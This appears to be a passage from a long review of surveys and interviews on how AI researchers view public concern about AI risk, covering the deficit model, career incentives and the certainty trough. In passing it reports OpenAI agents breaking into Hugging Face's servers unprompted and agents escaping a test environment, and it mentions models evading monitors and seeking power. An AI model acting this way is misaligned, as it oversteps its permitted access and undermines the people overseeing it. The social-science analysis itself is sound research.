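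Learning the arguments may make people worried, which would support Yampolskiy's view that ignorance causes scepticism. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, and those who work on AI safety use its vocabulary every day. A single survey cannot show which came first, and 111 people are too few to separate the groups reliably. Field later interviewed researchers at length, which is a better way to find out why they hold their views.

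In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues listed eleven traits that some advanced AI systems might have by 2043. The median respondent thought only one of them less likely than not, that systems would "take actions to attain power", which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. Respondents who thought this unlikely may never have encountered the argument, or they may have considered it and found it unconvincing.

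For a 2025 panel, AAAI surveyed 475 people, mostly about the direction of the field. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Like Etzioni's 2016 poll of AAAI fellows, this question was about what researchers would achieve, not whether it would be dangerous. Someone could doubt that current methods will get there and still fear whatever replaces them. The survey also found that 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing general intelligence directly. This is weak evidence of caution, because few people would choose the alternative when the first option contains the word "acceptable".

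### What the surveys cannot show about 2026

The 2023 and 2024 surveys are too old to show what researchers think now. The London team closed its questionnaire two years before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers, and before any of the resignations and dismissals of 2026. The 2023 respondents also misjudged at least one important part of AI's progress. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel some twenty years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, but AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026. Researchers who were surprised by this may have changed their minds about the dangers too, in either direction.

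Some researchers say the speed of AI progress has repeatedly surprised them. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, Stephanie Chan, who has worked in AI for a decade, wrote that it kept surprising her "no matter how often I update my predictions". But Chan and the other commenters chose to sign the statement and comment on it. The statement also came from employees of frontier companies, while most of the London respondents surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues were at universities, so it cannot show how those respondents' opinions changed.

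On 7 November 2026, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In 2023, 35% preferred slower progress, but comparing the two figures would show a change of opinion only if both surveys had reached similar researchers and offered them similar choices. "Slowing or stopping" could mean anything from a short delay to a permanent ban, and a sample of people who work on AI safety would answer differently from a sample of all conference authors. Until the sampling and wording are known to match, the new figure is a reason to ask Grace's question again, but it doesn't show how much opinion has changed.

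## Surveys of how researchers see the public

More than half of the researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey attributed public concern about AI largely to misunderstanding. Good explanations should reduce concern that comes from misunderstanding, but they may do little about concern with other causes, such as distrust of AI companies or fear of losing jobs.

### What the London respondents thought of the public

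For *Visions, values, voices* (2025), O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL's Centre for Responsible Innovation asked 4,260 researchers about the public as well as about their own worries. They reported that researchers tend to hold a deficit model of the public, meaning that they attribute public distrust to ignorance.

Some answers to the open question about researchers' greatest worry fit this description. About 200 people (5.4%) named the public's poor understanding of AI, more than named existential risk. One respondent, who was worried about hype, wanted people to know roughly how AI works, as they do with a washing machine. That knowledge might help someone who thinks a chatbot hates them, but it would help less for a translator who already understands language models and is losing work to one.

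Only about four people (0.1%) named the public's lack of say over AI. The London team also found that researchers want the public involved downstream, not upstream. Yet most respondents said the technology industry had too big a role in setting research priorities, which is a complaint about upstream decisions. Two-thirds also agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the effects. Accepting responsibility is consistent with keeping the public out of upstream decisions, since a surgeon can accept responsibility for an operation without letting strangers plan it. But a patient can refuse the operation, and people often can't refuse AI that an employer or government office adopts.

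Researchers at companies were more likely than other researchers to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. However, similar shares in every sector agreed that most people do not understand those risks, and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. A lower opinion of the public's knowledge therefore cannot explain the difference.

Company researchers may know more about what the systems can do, or they may dislike thinking that the public is partly right about their products. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Company researchers were more likely than others to name hype (7% against 4%) or jobs (9% against 7%) as their greatest worry, so they were not simply complacent.

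Whether computer scientists understand the risks best depends on the risk. They may know most about whether a system will resist its owners, but economists know more about unemployment. A man the police stopped because a face recognition system misidentified him knows something about that risk that the system's designers may not.

### What would count for and against the deficit model

According to the deficit model, people distrust AI because they know little about it. But people could know little about AI and distrust it for other reasons.

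The best support for the deficit model would come from an experiment in which researchers taught randomly chosen people how AI works and found that they worried less than an untaught group, and still did months later. A survey could give weaker support if people who did well on a test of AI knowledge worried less than people of the same age, income and politics who did badly. The model would also gain support if common fears turned out to rest on particular false beliefs and faded when people learned the truth.

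The model would be less plausible if well-informed people worried as much as anyone else, if experts shared the public's fears, if people became more concerned as they grew familiar with AI, or if people's values and circumstances predicted their worries better than their knowledge did.

Comparing experts with the public is easier than running an experiment, but it is a poor way to test whether expertise changes people's attitudes to AI. People who like a technology are more likely to study it, so enthusiasm may lead to expertise. Experts also earn their living from AI, are more often men, and are usually richer than average. If experts are calmer than the public, any of these differences might be the reason. However, it is hard to blame a particular fear on ignorance if experts share it.

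### Agreement about harms, disagreement about benefits

The London respondents were more hopeful than the British public, especially about whether AI could do any good. In the Office for National Statistics survey, 36% of people did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of the London researchers.

The researchers and the public had the same top three harms, so on these answers it would be hard to argue that the public fears the wrong things. *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (Tech Brew, 2025) reports that 77% of the researchers expected AI to spread misinformation, 65% expected companies or others to use personal data without consent, and 59% expected more cybercrime. In fourth place, the public chose worse customer service, while the researchers chose less contact between people.

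Luye Bao and colleagues compared AI scientists with the American public in another way. They used a statistical method that sorts people into groups by the pattern of their answers about risks and benefits, and O'Donovan and colleagues report the results:

| Group | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
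| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

If the sceptical group consists of people who see high risks and few benefits, as its name suggests, and the other labels are read the same way, then about 50% of the scientists and 47% of the public saw high risks, while about 62% of the scientists and 26% of the public saw high benefits. Scientists were therefore more hopeful than the public but about as worried. This fits poorly with the expectation that knowledge removes fear, although knowledge may give people more to hope for.

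The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American think tank, found a wider gap in 2025. It surveyed 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts drawn from authors and presenters at AI conferences. According to Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?*, 51% of the public felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts. The survey also found that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, but only 17% of the public did.

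These figures fit the deficit model better than the London ones do. But Pew asked people to weigh concern against excitement, so someone with serious worries and even greater hopes would not have counted as more concerned than excited. Many of the scientists Bao and colleagues called ambivalent might have answered that way.

Pew found that similar shares of the public (58%) and experts (56%) worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI. In both groups, men were more positive about AI than women, and ignorance is unlikely to explain the female experts' doubts.

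### Trust and values

Some disagreements between researchers and the public are about people and institutions, and knowing how AI works does little to settle them. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) asked researchers who publish at machine learning conferences which organisations they trusted to develop and use AI in the public interest. Americans had rated their own military among the most trustworthy. The researchers put relatively little trust in the militaries of the countries where they worked, and were wary of Chinese technology companies and Facebook. They had more trust in scientific and international organisations.

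The researchers knew more about AI than the public and were more suspicious of armies, which are among its most powerful users. Their knowledge of AI may have influenced this opinion, for instance by showing them how unreliable an automated weapon could be. But politics, nationality and the habits of academic life could have influenced it too, and members of the public would not acquire those by learning about neural networks. Zhang and colleagues also found that 68% of the researchers wanted AI safety, broadly defined, to have a higher priority.

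O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, directly studied how values influence attitudes toward AI. In spring 2021 they surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 students who were finishing an AI course in an online master's programme at Georgia Tech. They treated the students as experts, although only about 12% worked directly in AI. They asked about age, income and politics, and also measured four values: individualism, egalitarianism, aversion to risk, and scepticism about technology in general.

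Their statistical model accounted for 26% of the variation in how much the public sample thought society would benefit from AI. When the team removed the influence of the four values and kept everything else, including education and income, the figure fell to 11%. For support for government regulation, it fell from 20% to 8%. Two people with similar education and income may therefore disagree about AI because they want different kinds of society.

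That result is weaker than it looks. The team measured scepticism about technology by asking whether people agreed with statements such as "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable". Someone who agrees will naturally expect less benefit from AI, so this "value" is close to the attitude it is meant to explain. The model also left out people's knowledge of AI, so it cannot show whether values matter more than knowledge. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues themselves name technical knowledge as one possible cause of the gap between the two groups.

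O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also tested whether experts praise AI because they stand to profit from it. The students were much more enthusiastic than the public about self-driving cars and the automation of work, which both offer large commercial opportunities. However, they were slightly less likely than the public to think that recommendation systems benefit society, although the industry earns a great deal from them. The researchers concluded that values and background probably explained more than self-interest did, but expected that other kinds of experts might differ.

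The students' support for AI varied much more by use than the public's, which was similar across all six uses in the survey. The students strongly favoured AI in medical diagnosis, for example, but were wary of it in weapons and crime prediction, and were more likely than the public to want government regulation of those two uses. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues inferred that public attitudes might change considerably as people learned more, and recommended both public education and dialogue.

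These results give little reason to think that education would always make people calmer about AI. Americans who cared most about equality tended to support AI, perhaps because they expected a machine to treat people more fairly than a human official would. Developers increasingly recognise that AI systems can be biased, and if they explained this to the public, some of those supporters might stop supporting it.

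### Does knowing more make people less worried?

The claim that people know little about AI is partly true. In *'Scary Robots'*, a survey of the British public before ChatGPT, 42% of respondents gave a plausible definition of AI and 25% thought it meant robots. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites more recent polls in which many people could not recognise everyday uses of AI. But *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) describes a 2020 study of Australians in which most participants understood AI well enough, including some who thought they did not.

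Several of the public's doubts are also well founded. *Public Attitudes on AI* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026) found that most Americans knew that AI systems "hallucinate", or make up false information, and that only 26% thought the systems could tell what is true from what is false. But 41.5% at least somewhat agreed that these systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". That belief is mistaken, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers without being told to, and correcting it would probably make people more worried.

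Some fears do come from ignorance. Communications of the ACM describes a German study in which people prone to conspiracy beliefs were more negative about AI. British researchers who ran focus groups on military AI found that participants' assumptions came mostly from inaccurate stories, conspiracy theories and social media. The deficit model may be right about those people, but it describes the public as a whole poorly if others worry for better reasons.

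The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, surveyed 3,513 British residents in late 2024 and asked about particular uses of AI, such as a program that helps decide who gets welfare benefits. Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) gives the share who had heard of each use, and says for which of them people thought the benefits outweighed their concerns:

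| Use of AI | Had heard of it | Benefits outweighed concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | 93% | No |
| Facial recognition in policing | 90% | Yes |
| Assessing whether someone will repay a loan | 24% | Yes |
| Robotic care assistants | 24% | No |
| Assessing who is eligible for welfare | 18% | No |

People were not happiest with the uses of AI they had heard of, which suggests that unfamiliarity did not cause their concern. But five uses are too few to establish a pattern, and having heard of a use is very different from understanding it.

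The answers about welfare show how hard such data are to interpret. Some 59% of people were concerned about the use of AI to assess eligibility, but only 18% had heard of it, so most of those concerned had only just learned that it existed. A supporter of the deficit model would call this fear of the unknown, while a critic would reply that people found out what the system does and disliked it.

The change over time is harder for the deficit model to explain. By late 2024, about two years after ChatGPT appeared, 61% of people had heard of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and 40% had used one. Over roughly the same period, concern about most of the uses in the survey rose while belief in their benefits stayed level. Of the six uses that the institutes asked about in both surveys, the benefits outweighed the concerns for five in 2022–23 but only three by late 2024. People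 may have grown more worried because of the news, but some had direct experience of AI. Two-thirds said they had come across harm generated by AI, such as false information or fraud, at least a few times.

Concern was also higher among people with more reason for it. Police use of facial recognition concerned 39% of the general population, but 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people. Researchers have shown that some of these systems classify the faces of white men more accurately than those of darker-skinned women. People can object to a higher chance of being wrongly accused without knowing how the software works. Roshni Modhvadia, who co-wrote the institutes' report, told Communications of the ACM that the public understands what AI might mean for society without knowing the technical detail.

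Loakman and Lin's survey is a small test of whether technical knowledge reduces worry about AI. It compared 76 AI practitioners with 212 members of the public, about 30% of whom worked in technology but not in AI. The technology workers' answers did not differ significantly from those of the rest of the public. Working in technology is only a rough measure of knowledge, and with about 60 technology workers the survey could have missed a modest difference. But if technical knowledge strongly reduced worry, the survey should have shown some sign of it.

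Loakman and Lin nevertheless concluded that the public needed to become better informed and that practitioners should listen more to people outside the industry. Their data support the second recommendation better. Among practitioners, who were presumably well informed, 46% thought AI was having a negative effect on society and 51% expected it to have one in the future. Among the public, the figures were 83% and 77%.

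Studies do not point to a simple link between concern about AI and knowledge or experience of it. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier research, reports that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic about it but also more concerned about some of its risks. Jack Stilgoe, one of the London team, noted in King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* that even the heaviest users in a 2026 British survey were ambivalent. In Field's survey of machine learning researchers, those least concerned about catastrophe were the least familiar with the arguments for it, the opposite of what the deficit model would predict.

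The studies differ partly because "knowing about AI" covers several kinds of knowledge. A person might understand how a model learns, know what it gets wrong, use it every day or have read arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe. Someone may become more hopeful after learning how AI can find tumours, and more afraid after learning that agents have broken out of a test environment. In the deficit model, all of this knowledge is a single quantity, and trust rises with it.

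O'Donovan and colleagues also mention an observation from the sociology of technology that people who work closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step away, who rely on its results without seeing the difficulties. If that holds for AI, a short course could leave people more confident about the technology than the researchers who taught them.

### Problems with the comparisons

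The London survey compared researchers from around the world with the public of one country. O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial difference on any major issue between researchers based in Britain and the others, which removes one objection to the comparison. They also warn that researchers are likely to read the questions more technically than the public does.

The two groups were more likely to agree about the top three harms because both chose from a list that the Office for National Statistics had written. An open question to the public might have brought up worries that were missing from the list.

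Loakman and Lin's sample is the least representative. They recruited people through university email lists, social media, industry contacts and a website where people fill in one another's surveys. Members of the public who volunteer through Reddit for a questionnaire about AI may have strong feelings about it, which could explain why 83% of the public group thought AI's effect on society was negative.

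Surveys differ on whether researchers and the public disagree about training AI on copyrighted work. Loakman and Lin found that 90% of the public opposed letting companies do this without consent, compared with 64% of practitioners. In the London survey, 47% of academics would allow it only with the creator's explicit permission, compared with 37% of the British public in a separate poll. But a quarter of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers, and among people who gave an opinion, the share was about 49% in both groups.

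Those "don't know" answers may reflect the ignorance that the deficit model describes, or a reasonable reluctance to judge a question about copyright law. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024), a review of 44 papers that used public surveys about AI, warned that such surveys often have Western knowledge and values built into their questions. Susan Oman and Sara Cannizzaro reviewed about 350 pieces of research on public attitudes for *Re-viewing evidence as call to action*. They found that concern was less prominent in the studies than they had expected, and that some studies played it down by favouring the views of white, middle-class men.

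Asking researchers whether the public "worries too much" makes researchers the judges of how much worry is right. The equivalent question for the public would be whether researchers worry too little.

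## Interviews and first-hand accounts of why researchers dismiss or engage

A questionnaire can record that a researcher thinks the public worries too much, but it leaves little room for the reasons. In *Facing AI extinction*, a New Scientist comment piece, AI researcher David Krueger (2023) described the White House press secretary laughing at a question about whether it was "crazy" to fear that AI would kill everyone. He wanted to know why so many of his colleagues also played down the danger.

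Interviews and memoirs suggest several reasons why researchers dismiss public concern about AI or engage with it. These accounts need careful reading, because few people will admit to an interviewer that they mocked a colleague to protect a grant, though many will suspect others of doing so.

### The interviews and their limits

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. The team invited 182 people, and found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. Field alone sorted the answers into themes. The questions were about AI systems that might automate AI research,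 so participants' remarks about why colleagues dismiss such ideas were incidental.

In early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, most of them authors at two leading machine learning conferences, and presented them with the standard arguments about AI risk.

Jasmine Sun, a journalist who writes about Silicon Valley's AI scene, held hour-long conversations with researchers at frontier labs, some of them friends and some strangers. She described the conversations in June 2026 to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast. They were off the record and she did not say how many there were, so her account depends on her judgement of what was typical.

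*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) examines how the AI safety community, which raises the alarm about AI, sustains itself and produces knowledge. The study covers the community's web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. It can show what sceptical outsiders would have seen, but not why they were sceptical.

In *Diary of a Doomer* (2026), Krueger recalls twelve years of arguing with other researchers. "Doomer" is slang for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. Krueger also co-wrote the 2025 interview study, so the two sources are not fully independent.

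### Memories of broken promises

LeCun complained in 2013 that hype had killed AI four times, and the academics Field and colleagues interviewed still described a culture of scepticism shaped by decades of unfulfilled promises. One professor said that in academia, "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". Researchers who have learned to distrust promises that machines will soon outthink people will probably distrust warnings about it too, because both depend on much the same forecast.

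False alarms have the same effect. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages because it feared misuse. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini recalls arguing, as Google's representative, that this caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 did no damage, but he now thinks he was "right for the wrong reasons". The model was too incompetent to do harm, and he had not answered the valid concern about its successors.

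Doubt after failed predictions can also be good reasoning, since forecasters who have been wrong for fifty years deserve less trust. But when AI does progress, someone who doubted because of that record should revise their view, as Carlini did, while someone protecting the field's reputation has less reason to. A former lab researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside the labs remember the objections of earlier years, and that those objections "just turned out to be false".

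Krueger suggests that the leaders of deep learning, the branch of AI that uses many-layered neural networks, were protecting a success, whereas LeCun's remark expresses fear of another failure. In Krueger's account, they had been the field's underdogs, and when their methods were finally working around 2014, they did not want to hear that this might be bad news. Either motive would have produced the same calm statements to reporters, so we cannot tell from the statements alone which was at work.

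### Keeping outsiders out

People in Silicon Valley discuss an intelligence explosion freely, but a doctoral student told Field and colleagues that an academic who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Gieryn's idea of boundary-work would predict this, since calling an idea cranky keeps it out of science without a debate.

Stuart Russell is a harder case because he was an insider who had co-written the standard AI textbook. Krueger recalls that deep learning researchers still wrote him off as "GOFAI", short for "good old-fashioned AI", the hand-written rules and logic that came before machine learning. That label put him outside the group whose opinions counted. The scientists Gieryn studied also redrew the boundary of science when their opponents changed.

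Russell's main argument was that a powerful system with a badly specified objective is dangerous. That does not depend on how engineers build the system, so critics who rejected the argument because of his background had not answered it. His background could still be a reason to doubt his predictions about neural networks, because he made his name with older methods.

Scholars in AI ethics tell a similar story about themselves. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf edited a journal issue on power in the AI industry, partly because papers on the subject were struggling to get published. Metcalf says in Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that earlier reviewers had objected to naming power or to sounding negative about the computing community. If he is right, the field was resisting criticism in general, not only from people who feared extinction. But the papers may also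 have had real faults, and Burrell and Metcalf are not impartial judges of that, because Burrell's own paper was among those rejected.

### Never having thought about it

When Krueger arrived at the University of Montreal in 2013 to study deep learning, he expected to find that the experts had good reasons not to worry about extinction, were looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or had not thought about it. He writes in *Diary of a Doomer* that, mostly, they had not thought about it.

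Over drinks, one of Krueger's labmates asked what would happen once AI became superhuman. Krueger said he thought it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. They also seemed surprised that he had a view at all. He admits that he doesn't remember the conversation well, and his answer might have drawn odd looks even from people who knew the subject thoroughly. But a doctoral student made the same complaint to Field and colleagues in 2025, doubting that most AI researchers think about the problem.

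Gates's interviews come closer to a test, because Gates explained the arguments and then listened to the replies. Most of the researchers had heard of AI safety, but fewer than half had heard of AI alignment. Some months later, about half of those who answered a follow-up said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and roughly one in seven said they had done something new at work because of it. People may exaggerate such effects to please an interviewer, but the answers suggest that some researchers were unconcerned because nobody had made the case to them.

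Gates's interviewees were divided on whether the arguments were sound even after hearing them, so ignorance cannot be the whole reason researchers dismiss them. Ignorance can also result from disbelief. Most physicists have not read the literature on perpetual motion machines because they already think they know it is wrong. In Field's earlier survey, the least concerned researchers were the least familiar with the arguments, which could mean either that unfamiliarity leads researchers to dismiss the arguments or that disbelief keeps them from reading about them.

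Some people know neither the history of concern about AI risk nor the arguments for it. *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* replies to people who believe that the companies made up the fear. Its author had worked on AI risk since at least 2009, before any of today's prominent AI companies existed, and had heard others explain condescendingly that the whole subject was corporate marketing. A researcher who believes this will see no reason to examine the arguments, because their supposed origin seems to discredit them.

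### Grants, jobs and shares

A researcher at a frontier lab told Field and colleagues that academics avoid talking about an intelligence explosion because they might lose funding. That claim makes the labs look good by comparison. But the student who mentioned the "crackpot" label was an academic, and Krueger remembers meeting students at every AI conference who wanted to work on alignment but whose professors called it a waste of time. Students who need references from those professors have good reason to follow their advice.

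At the labs, by contrast, participants said that managers encouraged discussion of these worries, and one said leaders raised them themselves. More sceptical interviewees said this was because labs answer to investors and gain by exaggerating what their systems can do. Participants at the labs added that people who already believe in powerful AI often move there from universities, so the atmosphere may reflect who applied.

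An academic can gain respect by doubting that AI will become dangerous, while a lab researcher can gain respect by believing that it will become powerful. Career interests therefore help explain why the two groups disagree, but they cannot show which group is mistaken.

In Sun's account, pay affected where lab researchers worked but had not persuaded them that the danger from AI was imaginary. She told 80,000 Hours that it was "not an uncommon belief" among them that AI had something like a 10% chance of killing everyone. A friend doing an AI doctorate at Berkeley told her that about half of the friend's cohort had decided to finish early to take jobs at AI labs, and had chosen dissertation topics with that in mind. Some feared that people without shares in an AI company would soon belong to a "permanent underclass".

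Companies also decide which of their researchers' opinions the public hears. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee described the company's review of papers and blog posts as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, and few were about its quality. A former researcher there said that claims about AI's benefits faced a "much, much lower bar" than claims about its dangers. Researchers who expect a paper to be blocked may never start it. Worried readers can then take their silence for indifference, even if the researchers share the worry.

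### The belief that somebody will build it anyway

Sun asked the researchers what they would advise a 17-year-old with average grades to do. Almost all of them said they had no idea. They expected AI to displace many workers within a few years and thought it was a frightening time to be young.

She then asked why they were building it. Many hoped for an end to disease or for a life of leisure. Others believed that the path of technology was already set, which she summed up as, "If I don't do it, they're going to do it." A researcher who believes artificial general intelligence is coming whatever anyone does may sympathize with members of the public who object to it, and may even be frightened, but will see little use in talking with them because he thinks it can't change anything.

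The belief that general intelligence is inevitable explains why researchers don't act on the risks better than it explains why some doubt them. In the London survey, people who held this belief were more likely than others to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry. The belief may also be partly an excuse, since it lets people keep a lucrative job with a clear conscience. The competition is real, though, and one researcher who resigns will not stop it. But that doesn't mean nobody can, because governments have tools that individual employees lack.

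A few people ignore the fear of losing human control because they would prefer AI to be in charge. At a conference, one researcher told Sun he was less worried about what would happen to humans than about the possibility that "the monkeys are still running the show", by which he meant people. Sun thinks this view is uncommon but has heard it from influential people, and Krueger also met researchers in Montreal who held it. Sun's interviewer wondered whether it was a pose. Sun agreed that edgy humour was common in Silicon Valley, but thought such jokes let people express things they could not say seriously.

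In July 2026 Kyunghyun Cho, a machine learning researcher at New York University, remarked that many people in AI no longer listen to others. He was responding to a podcast, *Why public opinion turned on AI* (2026), in which Sun argued that people increasingly see AI as an elite project that they should resist. Cho's remark is one insider's impression, and it doesn't show whether colleagues who stopped listening did so out of fatalism or because they rarely meet anyone outside the field.

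As an example of the second problem, Sun described researchers she knew in San Francisco who looked forward to living on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, in a world without jobs. They tried to reassure people by promising this future, but she said the idea polls very badly because most Americans want to work.

### The rift between safety and ethics

People in AI safety and AI ethics often worry about the same companies, yet they seldom work together. *C022 83 percent homophily* (2026), a fact-checking note, summarises a study by Roytburg and Miller of more than 6,000 papers, in which about 83% of collaborations stayed within one of the two communities. Most of the links between the communities depended on a small number of people, as the best-connected 1% of authors accounted for 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between them.

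Ordinary specialisation could explain part of this. Someone who studies the inner workings of neural networks has little reason to write a paper with a sociologist of policing, even if they get on well. But people in each camp have also drawn boundaries that exclude the other's concerns. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from the idea that AI safety includes any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, which would include work on biased hiring programs. They argue that the field's researchers and organisations often talk in ways that conflict with this idea, partly because they tend to define the field by future catastrophe.

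On the ethics side, Metcalf dismissed the vision of moving beyond biological humanity through AI, telling Hendrix it is "so wrong, it's not even worth saying it's wrong". Burrell, his co-editor, also refused to debate on those terms, but she gave a reason. She would rather engineers applied AI to a specific problem, such as diagnosing a disease, because people can understand and control a system with one purpose more easily than one meant to do everything. Many people who fear losing control of AI would agree with her.

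The two communities may therefore dislike each other more than they disagree with each other's conclusions. Émile Torres worked on AI safety during ten years in the movement around it and now concentrates on ethics and social justice. This is evidence that one person can take both sets of problems seriously, though Torres focused on them at different times. The rift better explains why some critics of AI dismiss talk of extinction than why most machine learning researchers do, since many of those researchers belong to neither camp.

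### Disagreement on the merits

Some researchers have heard the arguments, have nothing obvious to gain by rejecting them, and still think they are wrong. Sixteen of the 25 transcripts collected by Field and colleagues contain technical doubts about explosive growth in AI. Participants mentioned limits on computing power and data. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having good ideas to be harder to automate. A doctoral student explained that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are very valuable, but even experts struggle to tell them apart in advance, so it is unclear what a model could learn from.

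These sceptics were open-minded. Only two of the 25 clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves, and 20 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. In 22 interviews, participants discussed milestones to watch for or evidence that would change their minds. One professor said 10,000 lines of entirely correct code would be enough. Others pointed to METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, and one treated 40 hours as a landmark, at a time when the best systems managed an hour or two. However, people who agree to an hour's interview on this subject are probably more open to it than those who declined.

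Gates heard different objections. Some researchers expected that ordinary development and testing would catch badly behaved systems, or that designers would not choose objectives that led a system to seek power. Both are engineering claims that experiments can challenge.

A broader objection is that the whole style of reasoning is unsound. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed the literature on existential risk for its unstated assumptions and found much of it speculative. They want less attention paid to worst cases and more to how institutions use AI, because any future AI will grow out of those arrangements.

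Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, accepts much of the premise but draws a different conclusion. Aviation engineers can aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours because they know how aircraft fail and how often. Navaie grants that nobody has such data for advanced AI, but argues that when a failure could be irreversible, missing data is a reason to demand more evidence of safety. Both sides agree that the probabilities are unknown but disagree about who should have to prove their case. Neither more knowledge of machine learning nor more courtesy would settle that disagreement.

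### The certainty trough

The observation O'Donovan and colleagues mentioned, that the people closest to a technology are often less certain about it, comes from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied nuclear missile guidance systems for his book *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). The specialists who produced the accuracy figures knew how much judgement went into them and had doubts. Officials who were committed to the missiles but did none of the measuring were much more confident. People who distrusted the programme or favoured a different weapon had the greatest doubts. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the line starts high, dips and then rises. MacKenzie called the dip the "certainty trough".

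In AI, the people in the trough ought to be those who invest in models or build products on them without training them. This fits what Sun told 80,000 Hours, that "doomer" is an insult mainly among venture capitalists and start-up founders. She said the label carries less stigma inside the labs, where technical safety work is well respected, partly because pioneers such as Hinton have raised the alarm. The London survey is weak evidence for the same pattern, since company researchers were more likely than others to think the public worried too much, and most of those company researchers presumably do not train frontier models.

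The interviews by Field and colleagues seem to contradict the theory, because the researchers closest to the technology were more confident. Those at frontier labs mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

The contradiction shrinks when we consider what each group is certain about. MacKenzie's engineers doubted whether a device was as reliable as its supporters claimed. Lab researchers may be sure that AI will become more capable but very unsure that anyone can control it, as Hubinger and Benton appear to be. An academic might instead be confident that AI is manageable because they doubt it will become much more capable.

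Academics' place on MacKenzie's graph is also unclear. They could be one step removed, since they use models that companies train, or they could be the alienated critics at the far end. Because the theory allows either placement, it can fit almost any result. None of these studies tested it properly, which would require asking people who train models, people who build on them and people who oppose them how much they trust the same specific claim, such as that a given model will not evade its monitors.

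### Did the safety community invite dismissal?

Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently, most academics regarded people worried about existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to what one feels about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Both suggest that the existential risk community's behavior affected how people received its arguments.

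Transformer describes a community with its own donors, training programmes and websites, where colleagues often live together and date one another. Much of its research first appears on LessWrong, an online forum that also hosts posts on transhumanism and on using technology to improve the human species. To join the more selective Alignment Forum, newcomers must win "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in machine learning venues, they said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, or were too busy.

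Specialists in natural language processing complained that newcomers from AI safety kept reinventing existing methods. In the Overthink episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said that people in AI safety were building rapidly on one another's unreviewed forum posts, and that many researchers considered the work pseudoscientific.

Navaie looked for independent checks in ten alignment papers and found that none cited a replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim, though nine discussed their own limitations seriously. Navaie coded this small pilot alone. It has no comparison group, so mainstream machine learning papers might have done just as badly.

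Some people inside the community accept the criticism. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts about their view of the field, and some said its mistakes included insularity, relying too much on theoretical arguments and promoting fringe ideas. The magazine Transformer was also criticising the community that funds it, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is one of the largest donors to AI safety.

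One reason for the separation is that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time for someone who expects superhuman AI within a few years. Machine learning researchers of every kind also post papers online before review, and some overworked reviewers use ChatGPT to do their reviews. Working outside the usual system also let people study problems that universities did not take seriously.

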